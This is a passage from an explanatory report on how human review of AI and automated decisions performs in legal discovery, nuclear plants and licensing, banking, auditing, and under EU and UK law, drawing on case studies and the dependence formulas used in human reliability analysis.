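The human team had tested its own work in the standard way, by sampling documents that the process had set aside. This check indicated that the team had found 100% of the responsive documents, but the expert's random sample gave an estimate of 64%. Cameron explains that the check could not detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The software was also trained on those decisions, so it learned the reviewers' mistakes. The clinic has the same problem when it judges its software by the errors its specialist finds. To measure a review properly, someone outside it has to examine a random sample of all the documents, including those that reviewers have rejected.

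The researchers later showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive. He changed his mind about ten and moved six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 12% of the responsive documents. But Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also have led him to reverse correct decisions, and no second expert checked whether his changes were right. The Redgrave result therefore supports using AI to sort documents, but it is weaker evidence that a person reading the AI's explanations will know when to trust them.

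The study covered a single, much-publicised dispute, so the language model may have had an advantage it would lack in a private case. The study also tested only yes-or-no decisions, so it does not show how well AI summarises the documents or builds a chronology from them, although lawyers already use it for both.

### What separates the two tasks

Document review can tolerate individual errors. The law requires a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, not one that finds every document, and most missed documents would have made no difference to the lawsuit. But a single invented case cited in a brief can lead to a fine, damage the client's position and make the judge distrust the lawyer.

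A firm can also measure errors far more easily in document review than in court filings. Keeling and colleagues used an expert's judgment on 1,000 documents to estimate the language model's recall at between about 78% and 94%, and they could have narrowed that range by sampling more. Like the clinic, a lawyer who files 30 briefs a year has too few errors to measure. But she can read every case she cites, while nobody could read every file in an archive of a million documents.

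The lawyer who signs a brief also has information the software lacks, such as what the client wants and which arguments the other side will make. A junior lawyer who has two minutes per document and a written test to apply has little to add.

Some documents in a large review still need individual attention, such as confidential letters between a client and her lawyer. If a software error sends one to the other side, a court may order its return, but the opposing lawyers may already have read it. A firm can use software to search for these letters and have lawyers read each one it finds, though any the software misses will still get through. Lawyers also need to read closely the few documents they quote in court, however the firm found them.

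## What does the nuclear industry know about second checks?

A nurse or lawyer who checks a colleague's work often starts from the colleague's answer. Nuclear plants face the same problem, and they use different names for checks depending on when the second person gets involved and how independently she works.

### From self-checking to independent verification

In self-checking, a worker pauses to confirm that she has the right action and component. In peer-checking, a colleague does the same beside her, before and during the action. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner's guide, describes peer-checking as an addition to self-checking, not a replacement for it. The colleague is useful because he has not been absorbed in the task.

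Concurrent verification is more formal. Two people independently identify the component and agree on what to do, and then one watches the other do it. Plants use it when checking afterward would be too late, for example when connecting the wrong wire could shut down critical equipment.

In independent verification, the second person works apart from the first. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, defines it as checking a component's position independently of the work of putting it there (DOE 1996). For example, one operator closes a valve and leaves, and another comes later and checks whether it is closed.

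DOE (1993) justifies the expense of second checks by arguing that anyone can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The argument fails if the second operator sees the first one's signature and signs without checking. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) therefore has inspectors check whether verifications are "truly performed independently".

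By these definitions, the clinic's specialist is closer to a peer-checker when she reads the AI's plan and reasons together, and closer to independent verification if she records her own key judgments before opening the plan.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to make it hard for one disloyal or unstable person to act, though it can also catch honest mistakes. It forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

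To prevent sabotage, the second person has to watch the work as it happens. An independent verifier should stay away until the work is done, so they could not stop a deliberate act. But two officers who watch each other closely can still both misread the same message. The clinic's main worry is an honest error in a plan, so it would gain more from a second person who works separately than from one who watches.

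### How much a second checker adds

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident need to know how often two people will both miss an error. Many still get that figure from a handbook written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) was the draft, and the final version followed in 1983.

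Suppose a second checker, working alone, would miss an error with probability N. The handbook gives five formulas for the probability that she misses an error that the first checker has already missed. The table shows the results for a checker with an N of 1% and for one with an N of 40%, like the clinic's specialist.

| Dependence on the first checker | Chance of a second miss | N = 1% | N = 40% |
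|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 49% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five have the form a + (1 − a)·N, where a is the degree of dependence. One reading is that the second checker repeats the first one's failure with probability a, and otherwise checks as if she were alone. The handbook sets a at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

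If two checkers each miss 1% of errors and work independently, both will miss one error in 10,000. With low dependence between them, both will miss about six in 10,000, and with high dependence about 50. At high dependence, the second checker's skill hardly matters, because even someone who never missed an error when working alone would miss half of those that got past the first checker.

Dependence does less damage when the checkers are mediocre, because the second one would have missed many of the errors anyway. Suppose the clinic hires a second specialist, as good as the first, to read every plan that the first approves. At the same costs as before, the clinic pays about $98,000 a year for her work. If she works independently, she stops an average of 1.4 of the two or three wrong plans that get past the first specialist each year, which prevents $288,000 of harm. With high dependence,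 she stops half as many and prevents $144,000. The harm she prevents exceeds her cost until the degree of dependence reaches about two thirds.

That limit is plausible. In the earlier example of software and a specialist with shared blind spots, the specialist missed 40% of all errors but 80% of those the software had missed, which is a degree of dependence of two thirds. A second reader who starts from the first reader's conclusion, whether that reader is a person or an AI system, may therefore add very little.

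### Where the five levels came from

The precision of the formulas is misleading. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have used these values unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate a from data. Students started up a simulated reactor, and the researchers looked at how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a particular later one. If w students fail at the first step and m of those also fail at the second, then

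a = (m − w·N) / (w·(1 − N))

For one pair of steps, two of 15 students failed the first step and both also failed the second, so a is 100%. Across the eight pairs that Yang and Park list, a ranges from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest value is above the handbook's "moderate" level.

But in every one of those pairs at least one student failed at both steps, and a pair without such a student would have given an estimate of zero. Each estimate also rests on only one or two double failures, and Yang and Park had to take the value of N from another method. Most importantly, the study followed one person through successive steps, not two people checking the same work, so it gives the clinic no figure to use. In one preliminary result, though, dependence was weaker when the two steps used different parts of the display, which suggests that a second checker who looks at a different source may also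 be less prone to repeat the first one's mistake.

The five formulas also leave out cases in which one failure makes the next less likely. The handbook does mention such cases, as when a mistake sets off an alarm and the operator becomes more careful. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, call this negative dependence. It does little for review, because an error the first reader misses in a treatment plan sets off no alarm. With a newer NRC model, analysts assess how the first failure changes the circumstances in which people act next. For a second reader, those circumstances could include a signed approval on the file, which suggests there is nothing left to find.

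### What operators corrected in simulators

*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) provides evidence on checking itself. The study, which Idaho National Laboratory carried out for the NRC, compares two existing data sets. In one, licensed Korean crews went through 165 training sessions in full simulators of a modern digital control room, where they could correct their own errors and each other's. In the other, professional operators and students worked alone on simplified simulators, so they could check only their own work.

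The table shows how many of the professionals' errors nobody corrected.

| Type of task | Alone, simplest simulator | Alone, more complex simulator | Crew, full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | No errors made | 11 of 12 | 12 of 27 |
| Planning and giving instructions | 13 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 106 of 146 |
| Carrying out actions | 27 of 34 | 8 of 9 | 67 of 77 |

Crews corrected more than half of their errors in gathering information, while operators working alone on the more complex simulator corrected one in twelve. In the other two types of task, crews did about as well as people working alone. Overall, the crews left about three quarters of their errors uncorrected, although not all of these would have been dangerous.

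Park and colleagues infer from these figures that peer-checking probably helps. They reason that people correct fewer of their own errors as simulators become more complex, so a lone operator in the full simulator would presumably have done worse than the crews. But no experiment compared the same task with and without a colleague, and some of the counts are tiny. The figures are better evidence that trained crews miss many of their own errors than they are of how many errors a second person catches.

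They also fit the idea that checks work best on facts that anyone can look up. A colleague who hears the wrong pressure can look at the display, but he has to understand the situation himself to notice that a crew has chosen the wrong step in a procedure. In older control rooms with physical panels, crews left 11 of 17 information errors and 11 of 20 errors of action uncorrected. The share for errors of action was much lower than in the digital rooms. Park and colleagues suggest that the digital rooms' large shared screens make information easier to check, while the extra work of navigating the screens may make errors of action more likely. It may also be harder to notice a colleague's wrong click than to see him reach for the wrong switch.

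Professionals on the more complex simulator noticed the three errors they corrected only when the procedure later led them back to the same task or equipment. The clinic could create a similar second chance by having staff compare the tumour's outline with a fresh scan just before the first dose. The comparison would give someone a reason to re-examine a wrong outline, even if the specialist was sure of it when she signed.

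### When automation takes over a step

The same study tested whether automation changes how often people make mistakes. Professionals and students started up a simulated reactor, sometimes raising the power with an automatic control and sometimes by hand. Students were about four times as likely to make an error on a task that involved the automatic control. Professionals were an estimated 1.7 times as likely, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

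The automatic control worked, but many students stopped watching the core temperature once they had started it. They had to keep that temperature below 399°C to prevent the reactor from shutting down. Automatic startup also has fewer steps, so a higher error rate per step need not mean more errors in total. Even the students' result met only a loose standard of statistical significance. The result suggests that a checker may watch the automated part of a job and neglect something next to it. The clinic's specialist could make the same mistake if software checked the doses so well that she stopped thinking about how they fit with the patient's other treatment.

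### AI in plants and in licensing

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, divides uses of AI in nuclear plants by whether they can directly affect the running reactor. Plants already use AI for tasks that can't directly affect it. They use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance, and engineers use language models to search and sort reports of past incidents. These users have time to check the output, but Bye warns that a mistake in maintenance or design can stay hidden until an emergency, when the operators have to deal with it.

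Bye writes that a system that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some work, but that an AI inside the loop, controlling a reactor, needs failure rates orders of magnitude lower. One possibility is to confine the AI to a limited task and have a conventional safety system shut the reactor down if something goes wrong. The case for safety would then depend on the conventional system, so nobody would have to show that the AI is always right or that a person would catch its errors. The clinic's exact dose checks offer this kind of protection against only some dangers.

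Licensing seems much better suited to case-by-case review, because a regulator receives few applications for new reactors and has months to examine each long, technical document. AI is beginning to be used in licensing too. In July 2025, for example, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool to assemble the engineering and safety reports that a company submits for a construction permit or an operating licence. Regulators could use AI to summarise an application, check whether it meets each requirement, flag anomalies and offer preliminary technical judgments.

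*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers how AI assistance could affect reviewers. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, and he wants regulators to use AI. He reports that large-scale use of AI in nuclear regulatory review was still limited as of July 2026, so there is little direct evidence of how reviewers behave when they use it.

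There is little settled guidance on human verification either. Stein says the NRC's guidance covers how it should judge automation at the plants it regulates, but not how its own staff should work with AI. A plant has to justify what it automates, assess the burden of monitoring the automation, and show that operators can take over if the automation fails. Stein thinks the NRC should apply the same discipline to its own use of AI.

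### Does a slow pace protect reviewers?

A licensing reviewer has advantages over a doctor in a busy clinic. She is not rushed, several layers of staff examine the same application, and she has to justify her conclusions in writing. Stein accepts that these conditions help but argues that slow review has its own dangers. After months or years of finding that the AI is usually right, reviewers may start to treat the lack of a warning from it as evidence that an application has no problems. They may also lose the skill of reviewing without it. A written justification is no safeguard if the reviewer has copied the AI's reasoning into it.

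Several layers of review can make this worse if each reviewer assumes that another has checked the AI's work. Stein cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

His example of a failure by a whole organisation is the American Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews who trusted the system's identification of targets fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this more to the way the army had developed the system and trained its crews than to any individual's lapse. The crews had not learned to verify the system's identifications independently. Unlike licensing staff, they had only moments to decide, but both groups can approve a machine's conclusion because their organisation has taught them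 to expect it to be right.

Stein's main remedy resembles independent verification. A qualified reviewer should form her own initial view before seeing any AI finding that matters to safety. The AI should state its assumptions and how close the case is to the limit, and link each finding to the requirement and the document behind it. Staff should do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills, and one named person should be responsible for each judgment. The regulator should also track how often reviewers accept the AI's findings and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch.

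These are sensible precautions, but nobody has yet tested them in nuclear licensing. Judging first helped the trainee teachers but failed in the heart-sound experiment. A licensing reviewer is more like the teachers, because she has to write down reasons that she can compare with the AI's. Links to sources make it easy to check what the AI says about an application, but they don't help her find a hazard that neither the applicant nor the AI has mentioned. To find one, she has to start from the reactor's design and ask what could go wrong.

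Inserted errors may be the most useful of these measures, since a regulator handles even fewer cases than the clinic. Bye goes further with what he calls a "wild idea", in which an AI system could randomly mix bad advice with good so that operators have to stay alert. That might work in training, but in a working control room an operator could act on the bad advice.

Bye also raises a problem that none of these measures fully solves. A later generation may only ever have monitored and reviewed, and he asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Occasional practice without AI may preserve an existing skill, but a new reviewer would need much more practice to acquire it.

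### What heavy review costs

Reviewing a nuclear licence application can take years. During that time the applicant pays staff and lenders, and customers go on using electricity from other sources, some of which pollute the air. In an executive order signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for these consequences. He ordered the agency to adopt an 18-month limit for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor.

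The dependence formulas partly support the complaint that parts of a long review add little safety. Suppose each reader, working alone, would miss 10% of the serious errors in an application. Of 1,000 such errors, the first reader misses 100, and an independent second reader reduces that to ten. If each later reader instead starts from the previous one's conclusions, and dependence is high, 55 errors remain after the second reader, 30 after the third and 17 after the fourth. Two independent readers therefore miss fewer errors than four who build on each other's work.

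A regulator could thus remove some layers of approval and become safer, if it kept the reviewers who work from the original evidence. But if a deadline requires the NRC to finish sooner with the same number of staff, the easiest thing to cut is the slow, separate analysis, because the later signatures take hardly any time. Reviewers would also have more reason to start from the AI's summary.

Counting the errors that reviewers catch may also understate the value of heavy review, since a company that expects hard questions has reason to find its own mistakes before it applies. The added safety is hard to measure because serious reactor accidents are so rare that a regulator could run weaker reviews for many years without seeing one. That is a good reason to be careful about cutting review, but it doesn't justify every existing step. Stein would require independent verification only where the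 harm from an undetected AI error is great enough to justify it. For a reactor, that would include the analysis showing that the core stays cool after a pipe breaks, but not the order of the application's sections, which software can check alone.

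## How do banks and auditors decide what a person must check?

A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, and a company's ledger can hold millions of entries. Banks and auditors must decide which items a person examines one at a time and which they sample or leave to software. They sort mostly by the amount at stake and how unusual the item is, but they also consider whether anyone could undo a mistake.

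### Two people for one payment

Under dual approval, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before the money moves. This guards against typing errors and dishonest clerks, who would need an accomplice. Many banks require a second approval only above a set amount, and a more senior approver for the largest payments.

A large payment puts more at risk than a small one, so Deming's all-or-none rule doesn't apply here. Suppose, with invented figures, that one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a second approver catches half of the errors, and each check costs $2. If the bank would lose the whole amount, the check pays for itself on payments above $40,000. If the bank expected to recover 90% of the money, the threshold would rise to $400,000.

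A fraudster who knows the threshold can split a large payment into several that fall below it, so a bank also needs to watch the total going to each recipient. A threshold based on the amount entered also won't catch a $5 million payment that someone has typed as $5,000.

### The Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank, which was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, in effect repaying loans that were mostly not due for another three years. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software could process the transaction only if staff entered it as a full repayment and diverted the principal to an internal "wash account".

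One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. The trial court found that they had to change three settings to keep the principal inside the bank, but they changed only one, and all three people believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, they learned nothing new from the warning.

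The extra reviewers added little because they misunderstood the form in the same way as the first person. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. A line reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would have helped more, because anyone who knew the interest was $7.8 million could have seen the mistake.

Staff noticed the error the next day, but by then the money was in other people's accounts. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and a trial judge ruled in their favour. An appeals court overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), more than two years after the payment.

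The judge also found weak controls on the notices that tell lenders what a payment is for. The law firm Lowenstein (2021) points out that Citibank rigorously checked the wire transfers themselves, and that a clear notice would have made it easier to argue that the lenders should have recognised the mistake. Better notices might have made the payment easier to reverse, though they would not have stopped it.

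### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, traces the error to four small payments that a sanctions filter had stopped. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, and the employee failed to delete them.

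A second official, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted the entry. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee caught the error that the second had missed, probably because he or she was looking at something else. The first two were looking at the payment form, while the third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, where an $81 trillion error is hard to overlook. This doesn't show that three reviewers are enough, since three had missed the error in the Revlon payment.

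Having time to reverse the error mattered as much as catching it. The credit was an entry between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, and the bank said its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. If the Revlon money had gone to an internal account first, a check the next morning would have been soon enough.

Software could also have caught the $81 trillion entry. The sum was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets, and checking it against the $280 in the original instructions would have required no judgment. Citi drew the same lesson and said it would keep "eliminating manual processes and automating controls".

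Both errors happened when staff used a workaround for an unusual case. Exception handling sends such cases to people on the assumption that they will do better than the usual process, but they may be using a screen they hardly know. When a bank processes a payment in an unusual way, someone should therefore compare the result with the original instruction.

These cases can't show how often dual approval fails. According to the same report, Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, where a near miss is a wrong amount that the bank recovers. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare Citi's record with the industry's. And a list of errors that got through doesn't include the ones a second approver stopped.

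### How auditors choose ledger entries

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, so she can tolerate small errors. Materiality is the size at which an error could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $40 million, that is $2 million, and the auditor might plan her tests around $1.5 million to leave room for errors she doesn't find.

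The amount isn't the only test. A $100,000 error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe.

Suppose customers owe this company $60 million, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that the figure isn't overstated by more than $1.5 million. In a method called monetary unit sampling, she treats the total as 60 million separate dollars, picks dollars at regular intervals and examines the invoice that each one belongs to. If she expects to find no errors, the rule of three gives the number of picks:

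n = 3 × $60 million / $1.5 million = 120

The interval between picks is then $500,000. Auditors examine every invoice of that size or more and sample the smaller ones, so a $50,000 invoice has a one in ten chance of being picked and a $5,000 invoice has a one in a hundred chance.

The method is good at finding invoices that are false or too large, but much worse at finding ones that are missing or too small. An invoice the company never recorded has no dollars to pick, and one recorded at a tenth of its true value has a tenth of the chance of being picked. An auditor worried about unrecorded debts starts from other evidence, such as payments the company made just after year-end.

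Auditors examine unusual entries separately, whatever their size. Auditing standards assume that every audit carries a risk that managers will override the company's controls, and they require auditors to test journal entries, the direct adjustments to the ledger that managers can use to do this. Software can search all the entries for warning signs, such as a round sum posted after the books have closed or an adjustment by someone who seldom makes one. People then ask for the documents behind the entries it finds. As with any exception rule, a manager who knows the warning signs can try to avoid them.

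An audit firm can't issue its opinion on a listed American company until a second partner, or someone of equivalent standing, has reviewed the audit and given approval. The reviewer can't have led the same audit in the previous two years. He examines the team's main judgments, such as where it set materiality and how it dealt with the riskiest accounts. He reads the team's files and talks to its leader but doesn't repeat the audit, so he can more easily notice a weak argument than a missing document that the team never requested.

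Sampling suits an audit because small errors in the accounts, unlike wrong treatment plans, do harm mainly when they add up. The clinic could still follow auditors in checking unusual items more closely, as long as the specialist also reads the ordinary ones.

### Checking the model instead of each output

When a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, staff may never look at most of the decisions. The bank instead examines the model as a whole, under a set of practices called model risk management. American regulators set out the standard version of these practices in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes three parts of validation: assessing whether the model's design makes sense, comparing its output with what later happened, and monitoring it as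 customers and markets change.

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes works well when there are many of both. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 30, so something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed. But the bank learns nothing about the applicants it turned down, some of whom would have repaid.

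A bank can stop reading individual loan decisions because, unlike the clinic, it has thousands of outcomes to learn from, and because one bad loan does limited damage.

Validation also depends on who does it. The agencies call for "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing for others to act on their findings. A validator who reports to the model's builder may have the knowledge but little reason to report the model's flaws.

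The 2026 revision relaxes the rules on independence. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance covered separate reporting lines and validators' pay in detail, while the new version says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart. Separation doesn't guarantee rigour, since a separate department can still approve models without scrutinising them. But rigour is much harder for an outsider to verify than a reporting line, so the change makes it easier for a bank to overstate how independent its validators are.

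The guidance also has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest monitoring the model more closely or limiting how much the bank uses it, which is similar to the clinic's cap on volume.

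### The gap for generative AI

The revised guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks must use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need.

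The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The piece also warns that a control can exist on paper without challenging anyone. It gives WorldCom's internal audit as an example, but those auditors were independent enough to continue after the finance chief asked them to delay their work, and they exposed the company's accounting fraud in 2002.

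In April, the agencies announced that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), the agencies had kept agentic AI outside their guidance that year, and by late September state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite course.

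The OCC then published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) proposes that controls depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC says it prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

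Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output and approves it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, how many actions it takes, and whether anyone can reverse them.

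Including volume in that list is practical, but a bank could use it to argue that an agent needs only monitoring because it makes too many payments for anyone to approve. The bank itself decides how many payments the agent makes. If those payments are large and hard to reverse, the volume is a reason to limit the agent. The framework would not force a bank to set that limit, since it is written for examiners and sets no enforceable standards.

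Banks may soon face this choice more often. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC said banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC also warned that such systems are hard to explain and that methods for validating them are still developing.

### Card payments and money-laundering alerts

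A bank's software has a fraction of a second to approve or decline a card payment, too little time for a person to review it. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If the software stops 80% of the fraud and wrongly declines 0.5% of honest payments, it blocks 800 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones.

Those errors are tolerable because each is small and people can correct most of them. A customer can try again, and a bank can refund a fraudulent charge. Banks also often text the cardholder to ask whether she made the purchase. She is an excellent reviewer because she has information the software lacks. Her confirmation doesn't protect her, though, if a swindler has persuaded her to make the payment herself.

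Within weeks, disputed charges also reveal much of the fraud the bank missed, so the bank can measure its software's catch rate and adjust the software.

Money laundering, the disguising of criminal income, rarely produces a complaint, so banks use software to look for suspicious patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just below the $10,000 at which American banks must file a report. An analyst then investigates each alert, comparing the payments with what the bank knows about the customer's business, and either closes it or passes it on for a possible report to the authorities. American banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, so a person has time to look.

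Most alerts are false alarms, and industry estimates often put the share above 90%. An analyst who dismisses nineteen in twenty alerts as harmless may start to expect the next one to be harmless too, much as people searching for rare targets tend to miss them. She also reviews only the accounts that the software flagged. Banks can test for missed cases by investigating some accounts that fell just short of triggering an alert, but they seldom learn whether a customer they cleared was a criminal.

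AI could reduce the number of alerts an analyst has to read. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, each taking half an hour to review, and 500 of them deserve a report. An AI system closes the 5,000 least suspicious alerts, which saves 2,500 hours, but unknown to the bank, 20 of those alerts deserved a report. If analysts checked a random sample of 300 closed alerts and found no errors, the bank could be 95% confident only that the AI had wrongly closed fewer than about 50. Checking 1,000 and finding no errors would lower that limit to about 15 and still leave most of the time saved. This check would miss cases that never triggered an alert and those in which the analyst made the same mistake as the AI.

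The OCC expects AI to improve the detection of fraud and financial crime and to free skilled staff for more valuable work. Whether it does so at a particular bank depends on which alerts the system closes by mistake, and counts of hours saved or false alarms avoided don't measure that.

Under the April revision, a fixed rule that flags certain deposits no longer counts as a model, but a statistical system that ranks alerts usually does. The revised guidance does not cover an AI agent that investigates and closes alerts. Orrick notes that the agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on money-laundering models without replacing it. A bank that lets an agent close alerts will therefore have to decide for itself how many of them a person should recheck.

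## Why might a person have to decide even when review catches few errors?

Some reasons for involving a person don't depend on how many errors that person catches. When a bank freezes a customer's account by mistake, the customer wants the money back, but may also want to know why it happened, give their side and speak to someone who can reverse the decision. The bank could halve its error rate without offering any of those last three things.

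### Answering for a decision, explaining it and making it

One reason is that someone should be answerable for harm. If a treatment plan harms a patient, the family can question the specialist who signed it, and a medical board can discipline her. Answering for harm can mean paying for it or explaining it. Payment doesn't require a reviewer, since the law can make the clinic liable for every plan it uses, whoever or whatever wrote it, but an explanation has to come from someone who knows the case. A specialist who signed the plan without opening the file can't explain much.

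The person affected may also be owed reasons and a hearing. A hearing can improve accuracy, because that person often knows facts that the decision-maker lacks. But many people would say that a tenant who loses her housing benefit deserves an explanation even if the decision is right.

Finally, many people believe that people should make some decisions themselves, such as whether to send someone to prison. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites the argument that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

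Arguments about accuracy can look like arguments that a person should decide however accurate the software is. Josh Becker, the state senator behind a California law on health insurance, said AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care, according to the California State Senate website. He reasoned that an algorithm lacks full knowledge of a patient's history and can make erroneous or biased decisions. Those reasons would no longer be persuasive if software had the full history and made fewer mistakes than doctors. We can tell the two kinds of argument apart by asking whether we would still want a person to decide if the software were more accurate. Many people would for a prison sentence, but few would for the arithmetic of a radiation dose.

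When the clinic's software catches 90% of wrong plans, the specialist's review costs $349 a plan and prevents $240 of harm. Keeping her would therefore cost a net $109 per patient, or about $33,000 a year. That may be worth paying to have a doctor who can answer for each plan, but only if she reads the plans closely enough to do so.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its results and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

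These general terms don't require a person to examine every output, but Article 14(5) does for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary skills, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

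The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of protection, so the exception could remove the check where an error would do the most harm.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for systems that the Act lists by use, including biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The delay allows time to publish the standards on how providers should comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

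### Two routes in British law

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets an organisation choose between involving a person in every decision and providing one on request. The current rules took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). They apply when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone is made with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22C requires the organisation to give that person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

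The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the result. She should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

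An organisation that automates the decision must instead offer a review afterwards. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer needs all the data the system used and any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months if the case is complex.

British law is stricter about health data. A significant decision based on such data can't be fully automated unless the patient explicitly consents, or the decision both has a basis in a contract or the law and serves a substantial public interest. If the clinic were in Britain, it would have to meet one of these conditions before it could have its specialist read only one plan in twenty and offer the other patients a right of appeal.

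None of the ICO's criteria covers how many errors a reviewer catches. A trained reviewer with the right data and full authority could meet them all and still miss most errors. Even these criteria are hard to enforce consistently, and ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement unevenly.

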